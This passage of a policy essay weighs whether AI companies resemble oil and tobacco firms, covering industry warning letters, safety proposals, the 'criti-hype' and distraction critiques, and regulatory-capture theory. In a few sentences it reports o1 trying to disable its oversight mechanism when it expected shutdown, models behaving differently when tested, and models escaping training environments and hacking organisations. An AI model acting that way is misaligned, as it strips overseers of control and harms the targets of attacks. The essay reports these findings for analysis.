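A general warning does not commit a company to anything, and the August letter is an example. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories predicted that attacks using AI would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet were at risk.

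The signatories told every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders and to fix its worst weaknesses first. They said security firms should test defences continuously and share what they learn about threats. They asked governments to coordinate the response, pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, widen access to defensive AI and "impose costs on attackers". They said frontier AI companies should provide responsible access to their models, along with funding, training and hands-on help. These companies should also make AI agents traceable and share good practice on monitoring, according to the signatories.

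Nothing in the letter would bind its signatories. It contains no proposal for a regulator to test models before release, for anyone outside a company to stop a release, or for developers to pay for harm their models do. It also doesn't mention that some signatories' own models had recently broken into other organisations' systems. Much of what the signatories ask governments to provide is AI for defenders, which several of them sell.

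In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch accused the companies of issuing this warning while "spending millions" on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards in Congress. According to Common Dreams, Branch also said that the industry had argued for years against government intervention on the grounds that it might make America lose the AI race with China, and now wanted the government to act fast. Branch thought the plan would enrich Silicon Valley without protecting the public from AI development.

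This is hard to answer as a criticism of the letter, but it is too broad as a criticism of the companies, because the more than 100 organisations that signed have different records. Anthropic, for example, had announced in February that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety rules, as Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026). That group directly opposed others that OpenAI's investors back.

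Hypocrisy of this kind also differs from deceit, because voters who know about a danger can hold the lobbying against the company. That difference matters in judging whether AI developers are repeating what oil companies did, though it would matter much less to those harmed, such as a hospital that hackers had shut down.

The proposals of September 2026 came closer to specific limits. Amodei asked frontier developers to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

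Amodei also ranked possible agreements between governments by feasibility. He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent, and argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

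OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety requirements a few days earlier, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). The company also promised to push for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

Giving outside evaluators access is a real concession, but it does not slow development. The proposed limits on speed nearly all depend on rivals or governments agreeing first. Companies have an honest reason to set such conditions, since one that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But a conditional offer requires nothing of a company until the others accept. ABC News points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. However, OpenAI said that it was holding off on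 going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which is a bigger sacrifice than signing an open letter.

### Whether anyone could know the risk in advance

Exxon's scientists forecast temperatures for particular years, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with what happened. Nobody has a forecast of human extinction from AI that can be checked this way. The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, relied on an international review by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which sorted the risks of AI by the strength of the evidence. In 2025 there was clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable output and violations of privacy. The evidence on large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control was unclear but growing. Some experts thought the risks in this second group were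 decades away, and others thought they could arrive within months.

When experts disagree that much, an executive who calls extinction unlikely may sincerely believe it. An internal memo describing the danger as serious would record one opinion among many, so it would be weaker evidence than Exxon's graphs. This makes the foreknowledge charge harder to prove but does not rule it out, since an executive can still misstate a private estimate.

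Developers have also measured some nearer dangers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for helping with serious cyberattacks, and that a revision within a few months might reach the critical level.

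Anthropic made a similar prediction in February 2025, when it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards. It required these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

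These statements are the closest AI equivalent of Exxon's projections, because people inside a company predicted what its product would soon be able to do. They are weaker evidence, partly because Anthropic both made its prediction and judged the result, whereas outsiders checked Exxon's forecasts against measured temperatures. A test of what a model knows about viruses also does not predict how many people will die, just as a global temperature graph does not predict flood damage.

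A model may behave differently when it is being tested, which is a further difficulty that climate scientists do not have. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model was led to believe that it would be shut down, and it tried to disable the mechanism overseeing it 5% of the time. But Bommasani and colleagues also report evidence that models can often detect a test, so the results may understate what a model would do in ordinary use. An AI company could therefore publish a reassuring figure in good faith and still be badly wrong.

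The evidence on hacking has become much firmer since then. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI models had escaped their training environments and carried out two hacks in the summer of 2026. An executive who now told legislators that the danger of AI hacking was imaginary would be much closer to Exxon's position than one who doubted the risk of extinction.

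But the developers published the 2025 results themselves, mostly in the documents that accompany each new model. To support the foreknowledge charge on biology or hacking, a critic would have to find a company whose unpublished test results were worse than its published ones, or whose lobbyists denied what its own documents reported.

### Companies that disagree with one another

AI industry leaders disagree widely, at least in public, yet the foreknowledge charge is often aimed at "the industry" as if it had one private opinion. The table shows what they said around September 2026, drawing on Huamani and Quiroz-Gutierrez.

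| Leader | Coordinated slowdown | Who should make sure that AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For | Outside evaluators inside each company, and governments |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For a slower pace, against stopping | Outside evaluators, under national safety requirements |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For, with details to settle | A standards body, probably with industry funding |
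| Elon Musk, SpaceX | For | Competitors, with a week or two to review each new model |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Evaluators inside companies, with a say for many countries and fields |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company for itself |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Each company for itself, with no new laws |

Huang and Zuckerberg are the most likely counterparts to the oil executives, but neither fits the comparison well. Huang's company, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips on which others train their models, so he is more a supplier to the frontier AI developers than one of them. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns. Both accept that AI can be unsafe but reject the need for outsiders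 or competitors to set the pace.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closer to denial in November 2025. After Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI carried out with little human help, LeCun accused people who wanted regulatory capture of "scaring everyone with dubious studies", Rogelberg reports. But he was disputing another company's evidence, and there is no sign that he privately accepted it.

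Zuckerberg's argument from customer demand applies only to harm that falls on the customer. He wrote that people won't want AI agents that fail to do what they ask, so companies have a "strong natural incentive" to fix them. But a criminal who asks an agent to break into a hospital's computers is satisfied when it works, and the hospital suffers. Petrol likewise did what drivers wanted while the damage from warming fell mostly on other people, which is why customers never forced oil companies to deal with it. Zuckerberg also cited the "significant liability" that companies face, but liability comes after the harm and is of little use if the harm is too large for the company to pay for.

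Disagreement between AI developers does not clear them of the charge either. Oil companies were separate businesses too, but the American Petroleum Institute and the Global Climate Coalition spoke for many of them. An AI trade association could likewise tell legislators things that some of its members do not believe. Anyone making the charge therefore has to name a particular company or association and show what its leaders thought.

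Opinions also differ inside companies. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying "the world is in peril", and described constant pressure, both at the company and in society, to set aside what matters most. Coxon accused his former employers of recklessness. These are serious complaints from people who saw the work up close, but they are about companies failing to do what they say, not about companies saying things they don't believe.

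A public split among AI executives may still delay regulation, even if no one is lying. Oreskes argued that oil companies gained from the appearance of a debate, and AI executives are now having a real one. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel. Politicians who prefer to wait can quote one group of executives against the other, so companies that want to avoid rules don't need to manufacture doubt.

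### The narrower comparison in the California Report

The California Report of June 2025 takes a position between the two sides. Bommasani and colleagues drew a lesson from oil and tobacco about information that only the company holds, without attributing those companies' motives to AI developers. When American regulators first required a warning on cigarette packets in 1966, they required only a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous", although manufacturers had much fuller evidence of the risks.

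They slightly oversimplify the oil case. They mistake the range of 63 to 83% for an accuracy score, and call the oil companies' internal evidence conclusive even though some industry scientists had doubts. Their argument still holds after both corrections, because it assumes only that a company knows more than the public does.

An honest developer may test for the wrong danger, or trust a result that was distorted because the model knew it was being tested. It may also withhold information to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. Someone who sees only the company's own summary cannot tell this developer from one that is hiding a bad result. Independent checks would catch both honest mistakes and lies.

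Such checks help a careful company prove that it was careful. Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure would also protect the company against lawsuits, and they cite the tobacco industry as a warning. The cigarette companies' 1998 settlement with American states and territories required them to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index found large gaps in what major developers told the public. The 14 developers it scored averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they were doing to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

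Bommasani and colleagues took no side on any bill. They set out principles for legislators under the motto "trust but verify", and the main measures were:

- public information about how developers acquire training data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release
- legal protection for whistleblowers, and for outside researchers who evaluate models
- a system for reporting harm that models cause after release
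- thresholds for deciding which companies the rules cover, which officials can revise as the technology changes

They also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

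These measures produce evidence, but a company could comply with all of them and still release a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency is not enough, because tobacco companies misled people even when the evidence was available. They also admit that their more encouraging examples, such as seat belts and building codes, differ from AI. Drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society, and those effects cross borders as climate change does.

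The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could do some of the independent checking. How much they can do will depend on details that Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to disclose, such as how long evaluators get with a model, how deep their access is and whether the developer pays them.

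## The claim that extinction warnings are marketing or distraction

AI executives' public warnings are the main reason to think they differ from oil executives. Some critics think the warnings are themselves the problem, because the companies benefit from them. These critics argue that calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which attracts investors and customers. They also argue that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI does now, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

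An extinction warning could work as marketing without distracting from other harms, or the reverse. It might raise money and leave the public just as worried about deepfakes, or it might take up most of a legislative hearing and scare investors off. Critics usually make both claims together. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who predict extinction mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment, and that their "extinction fantasy" distracts from the damage AI is already doing.

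### From "criti-hype" to the companies' own warnings

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the term "criti-hype" in an online post, *You're Doing It Wrong*, which Vice later discussed in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. He objected to critics who accept a company's inflated claims about its technology and turn them into warnings, spreading the hype.

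Vinsel mostly had outsiders in mind. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Vinsel called Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies" when they helped to write a newspaper article about AI's "godlike powers". Neither ran an AI company. By October 2026, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, had applied Vinsel's term to the companies' own warnings, describing them as "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". This is a more serious accusation because it implies deception, whereas Vinsel portrayed the critics he wrote about as merely gullible.

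Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru reached a similar view by studying language models. They co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's dismissal from Google. In March 2023 an open letter cited the paper to support a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bender replied that the letter fed the hype and that the harms had never been about "too powerful" AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people don't have.

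Bender and Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the fullest case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They listed harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They accused corporate labs of publishing pseudoscientific research that points regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

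Part of their argument assumed that the models were weak. They compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers questions at random. The comparison is much less convincing now, because AI models broke into several organisations' computers in 2026. But the harms they listed don't depend on how capable the models are.

### Whether AI companies reversed the tobacco strategy

Nicolas Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives did the reverse of what cigarette executives did. The cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, point to a much larger future danger so that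 present harms look small and only the companies seem able to control what they have built. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks.

Several of the facts he relies on are wrong or incomplete. He writes that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them kept to it. Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, did sign the letter calling for a pause. No pause followed, and Musk founded a new AI company that year. But the letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and more than 30,000 people signed it, including academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Sam Altman, whose company had the most to lose from a pause, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. The Institute did have a tie to the industry through the Musk Foundation, which Reuters noted was a major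 donor.

The letter's signatories warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and they asked for more regulation and for independent audits before companies train large models. The letter therefore does not look like an attempt to avoid regulation either.

Kayser-Bril also says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety published it, and the company heads signed it along with more than 100 professors of AI.

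His account of what governments did is partly right. He says official documents from before 2023, including American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But the White House's main 2016 report on AI described superintelligent machines that might leave humans extinct, though it concluded that the idea should have little effect on current policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, did quote the extinction statement to the European Parliament and mention American companies' voluntary rules.

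Kayser-Bril then says that within months von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. But in the same speech, she urged the Parliament to adopt the Act quickly. The EU adopted it in 2024, requiring labels for deepfakes and imposing duties for AI used in hiring and policing. The Commission did propose postponing many of those duties, but only in November 2025, and it cited competitiveness and simpler rules, not extinction, as its reasons.

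Kayser-Bril cites the hyperloop, a system of capsules that Musk promoted in 2013, as a precedent. He says that Musk wanted to stop a high-speed railway in California and that the trick worked. But California started building the railway in 2015.

These errors weaken his story but don't disprove his main argument. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well talk of extinction worked than that they agreed on it at a secret meeting. This is plausible, but he has no supporting document like the oil industry's 1998 plan.

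His best example comes from a court case in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued, in March 2026, that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Tobacco companies used to make the same argument. A company that disputes present harm while warning of future harm would fit both the charge of hype and the comparison with oil companies. Google, which owns YouTube, may be such a company, because Demis Hassabis has signed an extinction warning. Meta is a poor example because Mark Zuckerberg has rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown.

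### Mulgan's seven moves

Geoff Mulgan, who worked for Tony Blair's government in Britain, offers a motive for talking about danger while resisting control. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, starts from a contradiction. To raise capital, the leaders of AI companies have to stress how much the technology will transform the world. But if it is even a fraction as transformative as they say, private companies are hardly the best people to guide it. He thinks they avoid this conclusion with seven moves:

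1. Distract: set up ethics centres and safety projects as an alternative to legislation.
2. Amplify: issue vague statements about existential risk every few years.
3. Mystify: describe AI as magical, as Altman did with "magic intelligence in the sky".
4. Feint: call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.
5. Co-opt: get friendly people into key places and keep challengers out.
6. Threaten: warn countries that regulation will cost them investment.
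7. Block: stop governments from creating institutions that could challenge the companies.

The contradiction is real, and it explains why a company might welcome talk of danger but not a regulator with power over the company. However, only "amplify" is about warnings of catastrophe, and the last four moves are lobbying that a business might do without ever warning of anything.

Mulgan's main example of an empty statement is the open letter that followed a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. It's a weak example of companies frightening the public. The meeting included academics such as Russell and Max Tegmark as well as Hassabis and Musk, and the passage Mulgan quotes from the letter calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and doesn't mention extinction.

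### Whether warnings help companies raise money

AI companies have raised enormous sums while their leaders warned of extinction. The warnings have not hurt business, as Jacobin points out. That fits the claim that the warnings are marketing, but it would also be true if investors ignored them.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this better, because it attracted investors and also made people worry about where AI was heading. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, so they are not neutral. But the timing supports their explanation, since ChatGPT came out months before the 2023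 letters.

A better test would compare how investors value a company before and after a warning, or show some investors a pitch with a warning and others the same pitch without one. Without such evidence, the claim relies on what observers and rivals say. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of disaster generate press coverage and impress potential investors. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks the companies to stop "doom trolling" and instead explain the benefits of their tools and justify the costs, as makers of ordinary products do.

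According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman also accused Anthropic in April 2026 of using fear to market Mythos, a model that Anthropic said was better than people at getting past cyber defences. Altman knows what sells AI, but Anthropic is a competitor, and he had been issuing warnings of his own since 2015.

The marketing claim is more convincing for a warning like the one about Mythos than for a warning about extinction. If a model can break through cyber defences, a bank may want to use it to find its own weaknesses, whereas no customer wants a model that might escape human control.

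Investors are a different matter, because they are buying a share of future profits. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss, because profits are safe if AI stays under control, and if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to care about them. This is true of the danger itself, but not of rules to prevent it, since a limit on how fast companies may train new models would cost them money immediately.

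The marketing claim is harder to judge when it is made about published safety tests. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that companies volunteer frightening results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, because the stories are better than any advertising they could buy. But a company that kept such results secret would look like an oil company hiding its climate research. As with Baum's prediction, either choice would seem to confirm the charge.

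The article also suggests checking what a company leaves out, which would be a fairer test than asking whether a result is frightening. It says OpenAI told one alarming story in its GPT-4 system card without mentioning the prompts and human help involved. A company that cared about informing people would include those details even though they make the model sound less impressive.

### Experiments on distraction

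Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

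Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

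The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The p-values in brackets, corrected for testing many hypotheses, show how easily chance alone could produce a difference at least that large. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
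| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In February, contrary to the distraction claim, they also made people rate it as more capable of causing present harms. Only one result supported the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The June participants also thought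 present harms considerably more likely than existential ones.

Any bias the researchers had probably did not favour this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply to critics of extinction warnings, notes that Hoes publicly called such fears "sci-fi doom".

But the experiments measured ratings made soon after people read five headlines, and years of repeated warnings might have a different effect. Participants could also give both kinds of danger a nine out of ten without having to choose between them, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page.

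A later study suggests that extinction warnings don't hold people's attention well, which would make them a poor way to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied how to involve the public in AI policy. They found that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting engagement, and that concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

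### Whether legislators were distracted

Unlike survey participants, legislators have to choose between subjects, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. Lobbyists influence what those hearings cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals. But the review leaves open whether such talk affects political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

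There is some evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extreme risks had money and political access. But it doesn't show that this led Heinrich to neglect present harms, and Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI developer.

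Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction claim into two steps. The first is that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as letting executives dominate the debate or leading politicians to write laws only about future AI. The second is that those effects reduce action on present harms. They found little support for either step. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew.

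They concede that some trade-offs are possible. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on existential risk, which they consider normal for an international meeting. Governments did not stop regulating present harms, but they may have passed fewer laws than they otherwise would have. Nobody can say how many discrimination laws they would have passed if executives had never mentioned extinction.

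The House of Lords also said that fears of an apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### Who believes the warnings, and what they cost

The fear of a machine that escapes human control is older than any of the companies that now warn about it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) rejects two recent predictions of doom but traces their argument to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had no AI product to sell when he wrote in 1965, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014.

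Scientists with no AI company to promote share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google when he signed the May 2023 statement, and Bengio is a university professor. Such scientists don't profit when a company sells more subscriptions, though they have some stake in the issue because AI safety research attracts grants.

Employees are also hard to dismiss as marketers. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic before speaking out. Axios reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works there, then put the chance of AI killing humanity in the next decade at over 10%. Jones objects that neither offered evidence, which is a reason to doubt the prediction but not their sincerity.

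Gary Marcus (2026), a scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, calls predictions of human extinction absurd fantasies in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He says the constant focus on them has made things worse. Yet he valued Coxon's posts because they showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

The warnings have created political and legal problems for the companies. In September 2026 Axios described the AI labs as in "full panic" because the public disliked AI, and reported that the labs feared both parties would rush to slow or stop it. Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X, and many members of Congress called for new regulation. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and the Republican Ted Cruz, who had argued loudly for beating China in AI, said that guardrails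 were needed. Non-profits also rely on the leaders' warnings in their November lawsuit to halt development of the most advanced models.

A marketing tactic can backfire, so the harm to these companies doesn't show why executives spoke out in 2023. But a company that used extinction warnings only as a tactic would have good reason to drop them once they hurt it this much. Dario Amodei instead called for a slowdown in September.

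Extinction warnings could be good for AI companies' business even if every executive believes them, just as warnings about burglary benefit a company that sells burglar alarms even if there really are burglars. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings can double as a sales pitch for AI's extraordinary power. Executives may also consider investors when deciding how and when to express a fear they really have.

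The comparison with oil depends heavily on whether AI executives believe their own extinction warnings. If they privately dismiss the risk, they have no knowledge of that danger to hide, so the foreknowledge charge fails on extinction. They would still have misled the public, but by exaggerating a danger instead of denying it. If they do believe the warnings, they are being honest even when the warnings are profitable.

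## The claim that safety rules would shut out smaller competitors

The moat charge is the accusation that AI companies talk of extinction to obtain rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A moat is investors' slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. An executive who sincerely fears AI may still favour a remedy that hurts rivals. Oil companies spent heavily to prevent regulation, whereas an AI developer that fitted the moat charge would be seeking it. If a company fights a safety rule, that is evidence against the charge, at least for that rule.

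### How a rule can protect the firms it covers

The economist George Stigler set out the theory behind this claim in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in a retrospective that Stigler treated regulation as a product that businesses acquire from government and use to keep out potential competitors. He thought an industry would usually prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Businesses tend to get their way because a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars.

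Stigler went too far when he wrote, in his most famous sentence, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after him, calls this sentence the prime example of how he "overclaims". His colleague Sam Peltzman offered a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A regulator that demands proof that new drugs are safe and effective may protect patients, but a large company can pay for that proof far more easily than a small inventor can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Such effects can occur without corrupt officials or scheming executives.

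Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy, raising rivals' costs, in 1983. A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as it raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals then raise their prices or sell less, which lets the company charge more. If the market price rises by $3 a unit and the company's own costs rise by $1, it earns $2 more on every unit it still sells. The company doesn't have to sell at a loss or bankrupt anyone. But the strategy works only if rivals can't escape the added cost, which is why exemptions matter so much in the argument about AI.

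In the same year Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win political support. Baptists backed laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the same laws because they removed legal competition for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could give them money. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

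R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is useful, but people often infer too much from it. A rule can be good even when bootleggers support it, since closing shops on Sunday might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit. Their support is a reason to ask whether a different rule would protect the public as well and harm competition less.

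### What a fixed cost does to firms of different sizes

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork, whatever its size. A firm with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a firm with revenue of $20 million would spend 10%, which could easily be its whole profit. If the law exempted firms with revenue below $500 million, the smaller firm would avoid this cost.

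| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $200 million | 1% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $2 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The exemption removes all of the start-up's compliance costs and leaves the giant's unchanged. A firm that has just reached the revenue threshold is now worst off, because it pays 20 times the share of its revenue that the giant pays. That is a real disadvantage, but much milder than the one the start-up faced before. Costs also jump at the threshold, so a firm earning $499 million that won a new $2 million contract would spend all $2 million on compliance.

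Real legislation uses similar thresholds. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while SB 1047 relied mainly on a model's training cost. The law firm Jones Walker notes that a cost threshold could miss capable models that are cheaper to train. A revenue threshold could also miss dangerous models, because a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train one and remain exempt. Raising a threshold helps small firms but leaves more of the risk uncovered.

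For frontier developers, compliance costs little compared with computing. A $2 million compliance bill is 0.2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, so a newcomer that can afford the chips can also afford to comply.

A rule that makes companies wait for approval is much more likely to protect large companies from smaller competitors than one that makes them publish documents. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has to wait six months for permission to release its only product would spend $60 million in that time, thirty times the compliance bill. A large competitor could keep earning money from its older models while it waited.

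### Altman's licensing proposal and the accusers of 2023

Sam Altman, who headed the company then leading the field, proposed approval of this kind to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take a licence away. The agency would enforce safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Altman also wanted independent audits.

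He told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. OpenAI repeated the point in a blog post the following week. But if the threshold for needing a licence were based on capability rather than revenue, smaller companies would cross it as training got cheaper and they reached abilities that only the leaders once had. A licence that covered three or four firms in 2023 would cover more each year unless officials kept raising the threshold.

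That June, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's image to AI in an essay. He described the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if government approved a small cartel of AI suppliers and protected it from start-ups and open-source rivals. In October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun then accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI.

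The accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm owned stakes in companies that a licensing requirement might have hurt, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. In the 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture seem to serve themselves, and cite both men as examples. An accuser with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and the same suspicion would apply to Altman.

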